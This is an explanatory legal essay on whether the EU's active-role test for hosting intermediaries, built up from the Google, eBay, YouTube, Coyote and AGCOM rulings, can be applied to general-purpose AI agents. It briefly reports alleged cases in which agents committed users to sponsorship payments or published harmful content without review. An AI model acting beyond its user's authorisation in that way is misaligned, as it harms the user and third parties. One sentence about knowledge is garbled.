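# Can the active-role test for online platforms be applied to general-purpose AI agents?

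## What is the active-role test, and what is an AI agent?

The active-role test is a European Union legal rule for deciding whether a company that stores other people's information online, such as a web host, marketplace or social network, is exempt from liability for what its users post. The company is exempt as long as its role is neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive. It loses the exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the information.

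Lawyers call this kind of shield a safe harbour. Legislators designed it in 2000 for services that wait for users to upload content. An AI agent instead takes a goal from a person, uses a general-purpose AI model to select the steps, and carries them out with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment method. Whether the active-role test can work for agents depends partly on the purpose of the safe harbour.

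### Why legislators shielded intermediaries

By the late 1990s a web host could hold far more pages than its staff could read, and EU member states had different rules on when the host was liable for them. The EU adopted the e-Commerce Directive in 2000, three years before MySpace launched. The directive's text, published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, gives as a reason for the law that these differences were holding back cross-border services and distorting competition. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) adds a more practical motive. Legislators wanted to stop national laws from making intermediaries vet everything users uploaded, which would have stifled online services.

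*To Host or Not to Host* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) explains why simpler liability rules did not appeal to the directive's drafters. If hosts had no liability at all, people hurt by illegal content would have no remedy against them. Under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault or knowledge, hosts would have to control everything on their servers, which would be unpredictably expensive and would harm free expression. The drafters took a middle course, modelled on section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A host is not liable until it learns of the illegal material, and then it must act quickly. The US Congress had earlier gone much further with Section 230, which Busch, in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, describes as absolute immunity apart from federal criminal law and certain intellectual property and sex trafficking claims. Van de Kerkhof concedes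 that the European approach lets a host use its ignorance to avoid liability.

The directive sorted intermediaries into three categories. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, took over the scheme and has applied in full since February 2024. The categories are the same:

- **Mere conduit.** The provider transmits information, as internet exchange points, virtual private networks and internet telephone services do. It must stay out of the information altogether, so it may not modify it beyond technical handling along the way.
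- **Caching.** The provider keeps temporary copies to make transmission more efficient. Content delivery networks are the usual example.
- **Hosting.** The provider stores information that a user supplied, at the user's request. Cloud storage, marketplaces and social networks belong here, and so does paid referencing, where a search engine shows advertisements against keywords that an advertiser has bought.

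The category depends on what the service technically does, and one company can fall into several at once. The active-role disputes that matter most for AI agents concern hosting.

A host is protected if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content and, for damages claims, is unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. To keep its protection after learning of the illegality, it must act expeditiously to remove the material or block access to it. Member states may not impose a general duty on it to monitor what it stores.

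Neutrality comes before those conditions. A company can therefore lose the shield by playing an active role or, even if it stays neutral, by ignoring a notice. The two are easy to confuse. Van de Kerkhof describes neutrality as a spectrum from full passivity to full control, on which courts have to place each service case by case. The Google and eBay judgments set the first limits. The newest official wording is in *Information society services* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union about a judgment of June 2026. Under that wording, a host must have neither knowledge of the information nor control over it, and a provider can exercise that control through an algorithm.

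### A shield is not a source of liability

A provider that loses the safe harbour is not necessarily liable. According to the DSA's preamble, the Act's liability rules establish only when a provider cannot be liable for users' illegal content. Other EU or national law determines when a provider is liable. A claim therefore succeeds only if the safe harbour does not apply and another rule, for instance in trade mark or defamation law, makes the provider liable.

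Infringement and hosting protection were separate questions in the dispute between Google and the fashion house Louis Vuitton over keyword advertising. According to 5RB's *Google France, Google Inc. v Louis Vuitton Malletier*, a case note from a London barristers' chambers, the Court held that Google's own use of the trade marks in its advertising service did not infringe them. Whether Google could also rely on the hosting protection depended on its neutrality. Conversely, a host that keeps the protection may still face an injunction, such as a court order to take down a particular item.

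All this rests on an older distinction between liability for one's own act and liability for someone else's. A trader who offers counterfeit watches infringes the trade mark by his own act. The marketplace that displays the listing makes no offer itself, so it can be liable only through some link to the trader's act, such as knowingly helping him or failing to stop something it had a duty to stop. The safe harbour is meant for companies in the marketplace's position. It does not cover information that the provider itself supplies, as the DSA's preamble makes explicit. For example, a newspaper publisher may be protected from liability for readers' comments on its website, but not for its own articles on the same page.

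### The three-party picture

The scheme presupposes a particular cast. A user supplies information, a provider stores it, and a third person suffers harm from it. In the watch case these are the trader, the marketplace and the owner of the brand. (The EU term for the user is "recipient of the service", which is confusing at first, since in this picture the recipient is the one who sends.)

Under recital 27 of the DSA, users should answer for the illegal content they provide, and the injured person should, where possible, settle the matter without involving the intermediary. In theory, a claimant who cannot sue the intermediary can still sue the user, but that is of little help if the user is an anonymous trader.

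The user also has to be independent of the host. Under Recital 23, the host loses the protection if the user acts under the host's authority or control. The legislators' example is a marketplace that sets the price of the trader's goods. When the user is independent, neutrality always depends on what the provider did with an item that somebody else made, such as whether it only stored a listing or also polished and promoted it.

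### How a general-purpose agent works

Definitions of "agent" vary a good deal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025, required four properties without trying to settle the definition. The system must work with little human oversight. It must pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into parts, which in practice meant reliably making at least three tool calls on its own. It must be able to change things in the outside world, beyond conversing with its user. It must also handle vague instructions across a range of tasks.

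A tool call, the basic unit of what an agent does, is a structured instruction to take a step such as opening a page or filling in a field. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a restaurant table for Friday. The model receives the request and a list of available tools, and produces a plan and then a first call. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result to the model, perhaps as text or a screenshot. The model uses that result to produce the next call, which may be a search for another restaurant if the first is full. The cycle repeats until the table is booked or the agent stops and reports that it has failed.

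Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, have a useful pair of terms for the division of labour. The user has *goal autonomy*, the power to decide what to aim at, and hands over *solution autonomy*, the power to decide how to get there. Because of the second, they argue, an agent's actions can be unexpected even to the person who started it. (Words such as "choose" are shorthand here. Staufer and colleagues use them for computational processes and attribute no human-like intention to the software, and a legal analysis needs nothing more than that.)

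How much of this the user sees depends on the product. According to the index, ChatGPT Agent, which works in a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, asked for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser continued without such approvals once it had started. Some business agents start when an email arrives or a database changes, without anyone instructing them at that moment.

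*Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a new standard of care for developers, is motivated by cases in which personal agents allegedly committed their users to major sponsorship payments and communications agents allegedly published reputationally harmful content without review. It proposes that agents describe any high-risk act and get the user's confirmation before carrying it out. The cases are little evidence of how common such failures are, but they are relevant here because the agent's own action allegedly caused the harm in both.

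### The parties around an agent

The *developer* trains the model, the *operator* builds and runs the agent service, and the *user* sets the task. Sometimes one firm is both developer and operator, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT Agent, but nearly all the products in the index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the operator is often a customer of a separate developer. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' failure modes but not how people will use them, while users know what they want the agent for but may know nothing of the failure modes.

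Another party is the *website or service acted upon*. Staufer and colleagues observe that its operator may have no relationship with a browser agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms. The operator may not know that it is dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 products, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was at work, and six products presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

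The last party is the person harmed, who may not have dealt with any of the others. Reed and colleagues call this person the "recipient", which is nearly the opposite of how the EU uses the term.

### The step that has no place

The three-party picture assumes that the user supplies content and the provider stores it, which leaves no place for an AI agent's choices. The user and the injured person keep their positions when an agent is involved. The operator also seems to keep the provider's position, since it runs servers, stores the user's instructions and acts at the user's request. But the harm rarely comes from the instruction itself. It comes from a listing, message or purchase that did not exist when the user typed the goal, and that exists because of the agent's choice.

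The DSA's preamble recognises only two sources of information, the recipient of the service and the provider itself. An agent's output could arguably come from either. It may be the user's, because she asked for it and the agent only filled in the details, much as a letter belongs to the person who told a secretary roughly what to write. Or it may be the operator's, because the operator's system composed every word and the user never saw them.

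Software has been choosing which posts or products people see on platforms for years, and how courts treat those choices matters a great deal for agents. But a ranking algorithm works on items that users have already supplied, whereas without the agent's choice there would be no item to rank. Agents also do things that are hard to describe as storage, such as paying a bill or accepting a contract.

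The difference in knowledge seems to me-free observers and lawyers alike the more awkward one.

Knowledge raises a harder problem, because an agent may put something online whose contents nobody knew beforehand, whereas even when a host doesn't know what a listing contains, the user who wrote it does. Reed and colleagues argue more broadly that regulation assumes responsible humans who can foresee and control risks, and that autonomous systems weaken both abilities.

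### An example: 200 bottles of perfume

In a hypothetical case, a shopkeeper has 200 surplus bottles of perfume. She uses a hosted agent, meaning one that runs on the operator's servers, which the operator has built on a separate developer's model. She connects the agent to her payment card and to her seller account on an online marketplace, and tells it to sell the bottles for the best price. She does not suggest any wording or ask it to mention any brand.

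The agent then takes four steps:

1. It picks a luxury trade mark to mention in the offer.
2. It writes the listing, with the trade mark in the text.
3. It buys keyword advertising from a search engine, against search terms that it selects.
4. It posts the offer on the marketplace.

Neither the shopkeeper nor anyone at the operator reads the listing before it goes live. The marketplace stores and displays it, and the search engine shows the advertisement. A few days later the trade mark owner finds the offer and objects.

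## How did the Google and eBay cases draw the line?

Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive, the hosting rule at issue in both cases, covers services that store information supplied by their users. It sets conditions about knowledge and prompt removal, and excludes users who act under the host's authority or control. It contains neither "neutral" nor "active". The Court of Justice of the European Union read the neutrality requirement into the article from the directive's preamble in *Google France and Google* (2010).

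In both cases, the court took its definition of a neutral role from the phrase "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature" in recital 42. (A recital is a numbered paragraph of the preamble, which explains a law but lays down no rule of its own.) The whole active-role test rests on that recital, and it is doubtful whether its drafters had hosting in mind.

### Was recital 42 written for hosting?

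Nine months after the Google judgment, Advocate General Jääskinen wrote in his opinion in L'Oréal v eBay to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2010) that he had "some difficulties" with the new test. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives the judges a reasoned but non-binding recommendation before they rule.

Jääskinen's argument was mostly textual. Recital 42 describes operating a communication network on which information is transmitted or "temporarily stored" for the sole purpose of more efficient transmission. That fits a conduit or a cache, the two services that recital 43 names. Hosting seems to have its own paragraph, recital 46, which refers to storage and to removing illegal material but doesn't require passivity. The obvious objection is that recital 42 begins with "the exemptions", a plural that could cover all of them. He thought it referred only to the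 two in recital 43.

Without recital 42, a court would ask who supplied the information and whether the host knew it was illegal, and whether the host was passive would matter much less. Jääskinen would have treated marketplace listings as hosted as long as users uploaded them without prior inspection or control "involving interaction between natural persons" representing the marketplace and the user. He found it "surreal" that eBay might lose protection for guiding the contents of listings by technical means. He also warned that applying the Google conditions to marketplaces would seriously endanger the directive's aims.

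The Court of Justice of the European Union kept the neutrality requirement without answering him. Its reasoning on hosting in *L'Oreal and Others* (2011) does not mention recital 42. The Court derived the requirement from the context and objectives of Article 14, which it held to cover only true intermediaries, and cited its own Google judgment. Ten years later it cited recital 42 again. The dispute now matters less in practice because recital 18 of the DSA repeats the language, as the law firm Matheson notes in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*. But it helps explain why "passive" has been so hard to apply. A marketplace that sorts, displays and searches its listings cannot be passive in the literal sense that a cable can.

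### Google France: selling keywords

AdWords was Google's paid referencing service. An advertiser chose keywords, wrote a short message and entered a link to their site. When a search matched the keywords, the message and link appeared beside or above the results, under the heading "sponsored links". The advertiser paid per click. If several advertisers reserved the same keyword, their order depended on the most each would pay, the number of earlier clicks and Google's assessment of the advertisement's quality, among other things. Advertisers chose keywords and created advertisements through an automated process.

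In early 2003 Louis Vuitton discovered that Google searches for its trade marks brought up links to sites selling imitations of its products. Google also let advertisers combine those marks with words such as "imitation" and "copy". French courts ruled against Google in this case and in two smaller ones, involving a travel business and a matrimonial agency, in which the advertisers were simply competitors. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, then asked the Court of Justice to interpret the EU rules, and the Court heard the three cases together.

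The judges found that Google had not itself infringed the marks, because a company does not use a mark in the legal sense unless it uses it in its own commercial communication. Google only let its advertisers use the marks in theirs, and being paid for the technical means did not change this. The remaining question was whether Google was a protected host.

The Court of Justice held that Google did not lose protection merely because it charged for the service, set the payment terms or gave customers general information. A match between an advertiser's keyword and a search term was also not enough to show that Google knew or controlled what advertisers had entered. That makes sense, because a program can compare two strings of text without anyone learning what the advertisement offers. However, any part Google had played in drafting the commercial message, or in establishing or selecting the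 keywords, was relevant.

The judges called a provider's role in writing an advertisement only "relevant", and did not hold that a provider which helps to write one always loses the exemption. They also did not say whether software that offers advertisers the word "imitation" takes part in selecting it. They noted that Google controlled the order of display, partly according to payment, but did not say whether this made its role active.

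The Court of Justice of the European Union left it to the French court to decide whether Google qualified for the hosting exemption. In this procedure, the Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court decides the dispute, according to a note in a Court press release. LVMH, Louis Vuitton's parent company, wrongly announced on the day of the ruling that the Court had denied Google the exemption.

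### L'Oréal v eBay: helping the seller

L'Oréal sells its perfumes and cosmetics through a closed network of authorised distributors. In May 2007 it wrote to eBay about widespread infringements on eBay's European sites, and sued in several countries when it was not satisfied with the response. The English case, which reached the Court of Justice, concerned 17 items that individuals had sold on ebay.co.uk. Both companies agreed that two were counterfeit. L'Oréal did not claim that the other 15 were fakes, but objected because they were testers and similar goods not meant for sale, or stock meant for North America, and because some had lost their packaging.

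eBay's terms prohibited counterfeits and trade mark infringement. It took a percentage of each completed sale, and in some cases it went further, helping sellers to enhance their offers, set up online shops and increase their sales. It also bought keywords from search engines to advertise some of the goods on its marketplace.

The Court of Justice treated the ordinary features of a marketplace much as it had treated AdWords. A marketplace can keep its protection while storing offers, setting its terms, taking a fee and giving customers general information. It plays an active role if it helps to optimise the presentation of particular offers or promotes them.

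The judges reasoned that a neutral marketplace holds a position between the seller and potential buyers, and that it gives up this neutrality once it works on an offer to help it sell. They treated such work as giving the marketplace knowledge of, or control over, the data in the offer.

In the active-role test, knowledge means knowledge of the data, which is different from knowing that something is illegal. Suppose a marketplace employee rewrites a seller's description of a bottle of L'Oréal perfume, with no reason to suspect that it is fake. The marketplace still cannot use the liability exemption for that listing, because the employee knows its contents and has shaped them. Whether the marketplace then owes L'Oréal anything depends on national law.

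### Why protection is lost offer by offer

An operator that has helped with an offer cannot rely on the exemption "in the case of those data". The judges told the English court to examine eBay's role in relation to the offers in dispute, not the marketplace as a whole. If a marketplace has ten million listings and coaches the sellers of 500 of them, it risks losing the exemption for those 500.

One company can be a protected host for some of its activities and face ordinary national liability for the rest. Jääskinen gave the fullest reasoning for this. He argued that the directive exempts types of activity, and that exempting a type of company would make no sense. Few businesses keep their activities strictly separate, and any business model that fitted the exemption perfectly today would probably be out of date before long.

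eBay was a good example, because its legal position over the same bottle of perfume could change from one web page to the next:

- In a seller's listing on eBay's site, the seller used the trade mark and eBay did not. eBay could claim the hosting exemption if it had stayed neutral.
- If eBay had helped to optimise or promote that listing, the exemption was gone for that listing, although the seller was still the one using the mark.
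- In a search advertisement that eBay bought for itself, eBay was the advertiser. Jääskinen pointed out that it could not be the host there, because the search engine stored the advertisement. The judges held that the brand owner could stop such an advertisement if reasonably observant internet users could not tell, or could tell only with difficulty, whether the goods came from the brand owner or an unconnected seller.

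Under this rule, a marketplace does not lose its protection from liability for every offer because an employee helped with one. But claimants have to show what the operator did with the particular offer they complain about. That may be difficult for an outsider, and presumably more so as the help becomes automatic and leaves no correspondence with the seller.

### The diligent economic operator

A host that has stayed neutral must still meet the exemption's conditions about knowledge. For claims that may lead to damages, the Court of Justice said eBay would lose the exemption if it had been aware of facts from which "a diligent economic operator should have identified the illegality" and had not acted promptly.

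The standard is part subjective and part objective. The host must actually have become aware of certain facts, but a court decides what a careful business should have concluded from them. A host that read a clear complaint cannot defend itself by saying that it failed to draw the obvious conclusion.

It does not matter how the host learned the facts. The judges' examples were an investigation that the host starts itself and a notice from somebody else. A notice does not automatically end the protection, because it may be too imprecise or poorly supported, but a national court must normally take it into account. An email that identifies a listing and points out the words "tester, not for sale" in its photograph would probably be enough, but a complaint that the site is full of fakes probably would not.

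Jääskinen had proposed a stricter reading of the separate phrase "actual knowledge", under which good reasons for suspicion would not be enough. He thought knowledge could concern only the past or the present. He made an exception for a seller who lists infringing goods in September and offers the same goods under the same mark again in October, which he regarded as one continuing infringement. He insisted that one seller's infringement gives the host no knowledge about another seller.

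### YouTube and Cyando: what automatic systems know

The Court of Justice of the European Union returned to the line in *YouTube* (2021), a judgment on two German cases. In the first, the music producer Frank Peterson sued over recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman that had appeared on YouTube in November 2008. YouTube blocked videos after he complained, but recordings were available again within two weeks. In the second, the publisher Elsevier sued Cyando, which ran the file-sharing service Uploaded, after finding three of its medical textbooks there. Cyando offered no search function or directory, but it paid uploaders up to €40 per 1,000 downloads, and it had received notice of more than 9,500 works that people were sharing illegally through its links.

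YouTube operated far more automatically than eBay had when it gave sellers individual help. Users uploaded almost 35 hours of video a minute, and nobody at the company watched the videos before they went online. YouTube's software indexed them, answered searches, arranged results in rankings and categories, and recommended videos to registered users based on what they had already watched.

The judges held that an operator does not have "specific" knowledge of illegal content just because it provides indexing, search and recommendations. Awareness ends the exemption only if it concerns particular illegal items. Every large platform knows that some of its users break the law, so if general awareness were enough, hardly any platform would be protected, and the ban on general monitoring duties would mean little. A host can also remove only content that somebody has identified. A notice must therefore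 be specific enough for the operator to see, without analysing the law in depth, that the content is unlawful and that taking it down would respect freedom of expression.

Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe had described the diligent economic operator similarly in his opinion on the case. Such an operator must deal carefully with the facts that reach it, but need not look for them.

The judges also held that YouTube did not take on an active role by using software to detect infringements. Its Content ID program compares uploads with reference files from rightholders. The judges reasoned that otherwise the law would deny the liability exemption to providers that try to fight infringement.

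Both operators could also lose the hosting exemption by making their own "communication to the public", which copyright law reserves to the rightholder. The Court of Justice held that a platform does this if it contributes to illegal access beyond merely providing the platform, for example by helping to select illegal content, offering tools specifically meant for illegal sharing, or adopting a financial model that encourages such sharing. Cyando's payments to uploaders were an obvious candidate for such a model, and the Court left the German court to examine them.

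In copyright cases, then, the same facts can both remove a platform's exemption from liability and establish the infringement, but these are still separate questions. According to the legal blog post Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube/Cyando*, the judgment confirms that the exemption can in principle cover a platform's primary liability (as an infringer in its own right), even if the result in copyright cases is the same. The judgment also did not address the special copyright rules for content-sharing platforms that the EU adopted in 2019.

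### "Intellectual control"

The passage on indexing and recommendation concerns knowledge. The judges did not say there whether a recommendation algorithm gives a platform *control* over what it recommends. Saugmandsgaard Øe concluded that it does not.

He began from the fact that every host can delete what it stores and so has some control over it. The directive relies on hosts having that power, so having it cannot be what makes a host active. The control that matters must concern the content itself, and he called it "intellectual control". A host acquires it by selecting the stored information, by otherwise becoming actively involved in its content, or by presenting it to the public so that it appears to be the host's own. He described each of these as appropriating the information. YouTube had not done so, partly because it showed beside each video which user had uploaded it.

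Peterson and the French government argued that YouTube, like eBay, optimised and promoted content, through its page layout and recommendations. Saugmandsgaard Øe replied that they had misunderstood the eBay judgment. By "optimising", the judges had meant individual assistance with specific offers, not the general layout of the marketplace. By "promoting", they had meant eBay's advertising of selected offers elsewhere on the internet. eBay had also automatically recommended similar items to its users, but in his view the judges had not taken this into account. He argued that a company that writes an algorithm controls the conditions under which items appear, but not what the items contain.

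The wording of the eBay judgment partly supports him. The judges referred to help "in some cases" with "certain offers", and to the particular seller concerned, which suggests individual attention, but they never made it a requirement. In ordinary language, a system that picks one seller's offer out of thousands and shows it to a likely buyer is promoting that offer, whether or not a person made the choice. The argument also works better for YouTube, where the user has finished the video before the algorithm handles it, than it would for software that changes the item.

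The judges did not adopt the phrase "intellectual control" in their answer on hosting. They repeated the 2010 formula and noted that neither operator created, selected, viewed or monitored the uploads. So it was still unsettled in 2021 whether an algorithm could amount to control, and the Court did not take up the question until 2026.

### What counted as active up to 2021

| Conduct | Treatment | Source |
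|---|---|---|
| Charging a fee, setting terms, giving customers general information | Not active in itself | *Google France*, *L'Oréal* |
| Matching an advertiser's keyword to a search term | Not enough to show knowledge or control | *Google France* |
| Ordering advertisements partly by payment | Mentioned, with no ruling on its effect | *Google France* |
| Taking part in drafting an advertisement or choosing its keywords | Relevant; the national court decides | *Google France* |
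| Helping to optimise particular offers, or promoting them | Active, for those offers only | *L'Oréal* |
| Using software to detect infringing uploads | Not active in itself | *YouTube* |
| Automatic indexing, search and recommendation | Not enough for specific knowledge; not active in the Advocate General's view | *YouTube* |
| Selecting stored content, or presenting it as the provider's own | Active in the Advocate General's view | *YouTube* |
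| Contributing to illegal access beyond providing the platform | Exemption unavailable (copyright cases) | *YouTube* |

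## Does a platform stay neutral when an algorithm makes the choices?

In June 2026 the Court of Justice held that a company can control its users' information through an algorithm even if nobody at the company sees that information, and that a company with this kind of control is not a protected host. The case concerned a French app that tells drivers about traffic conditions and roadside checks. A month later the Court considered knowledge, the other half of the active-role test, in a case about gambling videos on YouTube.

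Lawyers disagree about how widely the June judgment applies, because almost every large platform ranks or recommends what its users post. Some of the disagreement arises because the app in that case worked differently from a social network.

### What Coyote System did with drivers' reports

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025* (Szpunar, 2025) describes a driving assistance service run by Coyote System. A driver who passes a roadside check presses an icon for that type of event and can add a personal message or a photograph. The service immediately passes the report to all its users, who can press another icon if they think it is wrong. An algorithm merges overlapping reports and removes those that enough users have disputed. Nobody at Coyote reviews what drivers send.

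French law lets the authorities order such services to hide all users' messages about the roads around certain checks, for example alcohol tests or searches for people wanted for serious offences. An order can last up to two hours for alcohol and drug tests and up to 12 hours for other checks, and cover a radius of up to ten kilometres. The penalty for ignoring an order is two years in prison and a €30,000 fine.

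Coyote asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree behind these orders. It argued, among other things, that it could comply only by monitoring everything its users sent, and EU law bars member states from imposing a general monitoring duty on intermediaries. The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice about that ban. It did not specifically ask about the hosting exemption, as Church (2026) points out in *EU*, a commentary from the law firm Linklaters. The ban protects only intermediaries, so the Court considered whether a service like Coyote's is one. It heard the case together with WebGroup Czech Republic, a dispute about age checks on pornographic websites, so lawyers cite the judgment under either name.

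### Why automation is no excuse

The reasoning on hosting takes up paragraphs 106 to 112 of the judgment. The Court restated it in its July ruling on YouTube, which a German law firm reprinted in full as kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026). It runs as follows:

1. A service that stores users' information and also shares it can count as hosting, but storage alone does not make it a hosting service (paragraphs 106 and 107).
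2. The provider must also be neutral, on the same test as in the YouTube case (108 and 109).
3. Knowledge and control are alternatives, and each is independent of the other. A provider that controls the information loses the exemption even if, because the processing is automatic, it never becomes aware of it (110).
4. A provider can exercise control by fixing in advance, through its algorithm, the conditions for showing or not showing information. It makes no difference that it never steps in to promote, modify or delete a particular item (111).
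5. Merely categorising and indexing information to make it more accessible is not control. A provider does have control if its algorithm determines, in its own interest or that of its service, "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" the information goes out (112).

Coyote's defence had rested on automation. According to Szpunar, the company argued that its users "generate, classify, modify and remove reports from start to finish". This is true in one sense, since a report disappears only when other drivers dispute it, but Coyote decides how many objections are enough. If it sets the number at five, no employee deletes the report of a police check outside Lyon, but the company has already decided that five objections will delete it and four will not. Under the Court's reasoning, a company that writes such a rule controls what happens every time the rule applies.

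The judges thus did not accept the Advocate General's distinction in the YouTube case between controlling how items appear and controlling the items themselves.

The words "in the interest of the operator or its service" are harder to interpret. They resemble an argument from the Google keyword case, in which, as Szpunar recounts, Advocate General Poiares Maduro considered Google's ordinary search results neutral because their order depended on relevance to the search and not on Google's interest in any particular site. The judges did not use that criterion in 2010. If they have now adopted something like it, a ranking that favours the platform's own products or advertising income would count as control, and a ranking by relevance might not. But "or its service" makes the wording much wider, because showing people relevant content also benefits the service. It is difficult to think of a commercial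 ranking system that would clearly fall outside the phrase.

ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) explains that a provider with control also loses the protection of the ban on general monitoring duties. This changed little for Coyote, because France could order it to hide the reports even if it was a host. Each order concerned a particular check, and the company could block the messages automatically without reading them. The loss could matter a great deal for a social network, though, because EU intermediary law would no longer stop a member state from requiring it to monitor everything users upload.

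### The "information layer", and what the French court must decide

Szpunar had proposed a narrower ground for much the same result. In his view, a service like Coyote's was not hosting, because a host stores what users upload and passes it on unchanged. Coyote instead combined drivers' reports into a single, up-to-date picture of the traffic, a new "information layer" in which the individual contributions were no longer identifiable.

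This argument is weakest for the first report of an event, which reaches other drivers immediately and unaltered. Szpunar answered that a host circulates an item at the user's request and that the user keeps some control over whether it stays online. On Coyote, however, the algorithm's result could override the driver's decision to publish.

In case the judges disagreed, he added that Coyote had an active role anyway. Through its programming, Coyote determined how much information, and of what quality, was needed to confirm or remove an event, and its criteria could include how reliable a particular user was. He did not think that offering users a fixed set of event categories amounted to control. He also thought that a provider does not stop being a host solely because it indexes content and recommends some of it to users, "without removing or hiding other content". Under his test, YouTube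 would therefore probably not have lost its status as a host because of its recommendations.

The Court's test has no such reservation for recommendations, and it refers expressly to the order of priority. That is a much larger claim than the case needed. A court could have held that a company which merges thousands of reports into its own traffic map is responsible for the map, and said nothing about feeds of other people's posts. (The distinction between sorting and composing will matter again for AI agents.)

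The judges left the Conseil d'État to decide whether Coyote itself was a host. García Vidal (2026), in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*, and the Belgian law firm De Bandt, in its note *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, both stress this. The heading of the CJEU press release says that providers "are liable for the content and information they control", which conflates losing the liability shield with being liable. Nobody was claiming damages from Coyote, which was trying to get a decree annulled.

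### AGCOM v Google: what a review tells the reviewer

The July judgment arose from a dispute over a 2018 Italian law that bans all advertising of gambling for money, including indirect advertising. In July 2022 AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, fined Google €750,000 over 630 YouTube videos and ordered it to remove them. Szpunar (2025), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 27 November 2025*, reports that the videos were on five channels belonging to a creator called Spike and that Google deleted them after the decision. The channels promoted gambling sites and invited viewers of any age to send in videos of their own winnings in return for payment.

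Spike belonged to the YouTube Partner Programme, under which Google shares advertising revenue with creators and collects payments from their subscribers. To join, a creator needs a minimum number of subscribers and viewing hours and must pass a review. Google examines the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and metadata such as titles and descriptions, but does not go through every video.

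Google argued that it was a passive host, that it had not known the videos were illegal, and that creators joined the programme simply by accepting a standard contract. An administrative court in Lazio agreed that Google was exempt. AGCOM appealed to the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The judges first explained that a platform can still be a protected host if it comes across a particular illegal video by chance or learns of it from somebody else's notice. If either kind of knowledge made a platform active, any host that learned of illegal material would already be outside the exemption, and the rule that a host keeps its protection by promptly removing such material would be pointless. The judges also confirmed that using software to detect illegal content does not make a platform active.

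They treated the partner review differently. A platform loses the exemption if its own activity leads it to know the "essential content" of what a user has uploaded, even if it does not know everything it hosts. In their view, the review gave YouTube this knowledge, whether people or software carried it out. The review came on top of the standard checks that YouTube applies to all videos, it looked at originality and quality, and creators had to pass it before they could share in the revenue.

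The judges did not explain how a program's output becomes something a company knows. YouTube's indexing software also processes titles and descriptions, and in 2021 the Court had held that indexing gives YouTube no specific knowledge of illegal content, so the technology cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Google reviewed these channels to decide whether to go into business with them. A company that acts on the result of a review can hardly say that it does not know the result, even if no employee read it.

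In *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objects that the Court "appears to leap from eligibility reviews to specific knowledge of illegal content". The objection is only partly right, because knowledge of the content has been enough to make a platform active since the eBay judgment. But the Court also said that Google "could not reasonably have been unaware" that the channels contained gambling advertisements in breach of Italian law.

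That was a short step on these facts, because Italy bans all such advertising and gambling was the channels' main theme. It would be a much longer step if a cooking channel passed the same review and one of its videos contained a defamatory remark. Google would know the channel's theme and perhaps the titles of its popular videos. The Court's formal answer makes no exception for such a case, but the offer-by-offer approach in the eBay judgment would be a reason to read it narrowly.

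According to *Multimedia platforms* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the Italian court must still verify whether Google could reasonably have been unaware of what the channels contained. If Google loses the exemption, the fine rests separately on the 2018 law, which makes the owner of the medium or site liable alongside the advertiser and sets the fine at 20% of the advertising's value, with a minimum of €50,000 for each infringement.

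### Russmedia: a claim the shield does not cover

In December 2025 the Court had already limited the exemption in another way. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reports that an unknown user of publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, placed a sexual advertisement using a woman's photograph and personal data without her consent. Russmedia removed it after a complaint, but by then the material had spread across the internet, according to Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht Juni 2026* (2026).

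The judges held that Russmedia and the advertiser were joint controllers, the term in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for parties that share responsibility for processing personal data. According to Church's summary, the hosting exemption does not apply to liability under the GDPR, and a marketplace may have to review advertisements before publication. Russmedia therefore could not defeat the claim by arguing that it was a neutral host. Radlanski, in *CJEU's Russmedia decision expands platform controller duties under GDPR*, thinks the judgment combines established case law and adds no fundamentally new principles. It still seriously limits the exemption for platforms, because much of what users post is about other people.

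### Is ordering content the same as controlling it?

Coyote has drawn the strongest reactions. The day after the judgment, Church wrote that the Court had "largely swept away" the hosting defence, and that using any automatic recommender or moderation system might now cause a platform to lose it. He expects claimants to prefer suing platforms, which are easy to find and can pay, over pursuing anonymous users.

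EFF argues more carefully from principle, following the Advocate General's reasoning in the YouTube case. He reasoned that every host has some control over what it stores, so a platform should lose the exemption only if it controls the content itself, and that ordering items is not that kind of control. EFF adds that in 2021 the Court still assumed a platform that ranked and recommended videos could be a host, but concedes that this passage was mainly about knowledge. It also worries that platforms that fear liability will monitor users more closely and remove lawful posts to be safe.

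EFF also cites the DSA negotiations, in which it says lawmakers rejected proposals to remove the exemption from platforms that "optimize, classify, organize or otherwise promote" content. EFF campaigned against those proposals, so it has an interest in how their rejection is read, though it was presumably well placed to know what happened to them. Even if EFF's account is right, the eBay judgment already treated optimising and promoting particular offers as active, and lawmakers did not overturn that rule by declining to adopt a broader one. They also kept the word "control" without defining it.

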